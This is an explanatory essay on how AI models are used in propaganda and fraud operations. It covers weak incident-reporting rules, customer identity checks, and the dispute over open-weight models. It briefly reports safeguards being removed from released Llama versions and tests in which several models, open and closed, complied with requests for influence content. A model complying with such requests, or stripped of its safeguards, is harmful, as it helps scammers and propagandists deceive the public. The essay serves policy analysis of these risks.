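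Neither the United States nor the EU has incident-reporting rules designed for influence or fraud operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, concerns incidents such as a dangerous loss of control over a model or a catastrophe that kills many people. Few propaganda campaigns or scams would qualify. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, to include serious harm to health or property and breaches of fundamental rights. The code of practice for general-purpose models also lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. A large campaign might qualify, but a small one, such as fifty comments about a wind farm, would not. The case reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are therefore largely voluntary.

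Customer identification would help most with account-level attribution. The US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it has apparently never finalised the rule. Checks would also be imperfect. The legal blog internetcases describes a 2026 lawsuit in which Microsoft accused two people of using forged documents to get past identity checks and create more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts, which they used to obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy. Revoking the certificates had not stopped them. A reseller with genuine papers could also pass the checks and then serve hundreds of anonymous customers.

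### The dispute over open-weight models

Customer checks and bans work only when a company controls access to the model. Critics of open-weight models argue that once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can ban a user or hold anyone to account.

CopyCop shows the limits of bans. When its operators had trouble with Western AI services, they set up their own server, which no AI company could close. A model's developer can't recall published weights or repair their safeguards either, and others have already removed those safeguards from versions of Llama.

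Holding people accountable does not always depend on an AI company's help. The US and the EU sanctioned people behind CopyCop without any AI company supplying the operation's prompts. If the magician in the New Hampshire case had used an open voice model on a laptop, ElevenLabs would have had no account to suspend, but the phone records, emails and $150 payment would still have led to Kramer.

Defenders of open release reply that it adds little harm, because operators could do the same work with closed models or with people. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks.

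Open models have become more capable since then, and a small one is enough for much of this work. Olejnik ran a whole propaganda pipeline on ordinary hardware. Local models wrote and checked 11,520 replies without any human review. He measured whether the replies fitted their personas, but not whether they persuaded anyone. He concluded that defenders should focus on detecting campaigns instead of restricting access to models.

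Olejnik also wrote in 2025 that no confirmed state actor had run a significant operation on a hosted model, and suggested that such actors avoid services that could expose them. This has not held up well, since "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT while running one of the most far-reaching operations OpenAI has disrupted, and Anthropic has linked Claude users to Emirati officials. Many operators evidently accept the risk of exposure for convenience. If so, monitoring closed models remains worthwhile even though open ones are available. The published cases can't show what share of operators has moved to open models, because those operators are much harder to find.

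Openness is also a poor guide to how readily a model will comply. In the tests by Quelle and colleagues, the most compliant models were Mistral's Ministral models, whose weights anyone can download. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, complied nearly half the time. A closed model helps defenders only if its provider makes it refuse or looks for abuse.

Another argument for open release is that campaigns are limited by distribution rather than writing. "Stop News" supports this, since better tools did not give the operation much of an audience. "Bogus Bylines" is evidence against it, because polished articles helped its invented journalists get published in real outlets.

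The argument is weakest for fraud. A scammer needs only one victim at a time, and the slow part is often the conversation, which a model can translate or conduct. Without Claude, the Chinese dating-app studio would have needed a large staff to write the same messages. Anthropic could stop the studio because the model was closed. If the studio had used a good enough open model, it would have had to worry mainly about app stores, payment companies and the police.

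Defenders also warn that closed services concentrate surveillance in a few companies. The evidence is strong, since Anthropic found the dating-app studio by examining a service in which thousands of unsuspecting people confided. A dissident who runs an open model at home leaves no prompts for a company to read or a government to demand. The Chinese police teams that reportedly tested DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines would have had the same privacy.
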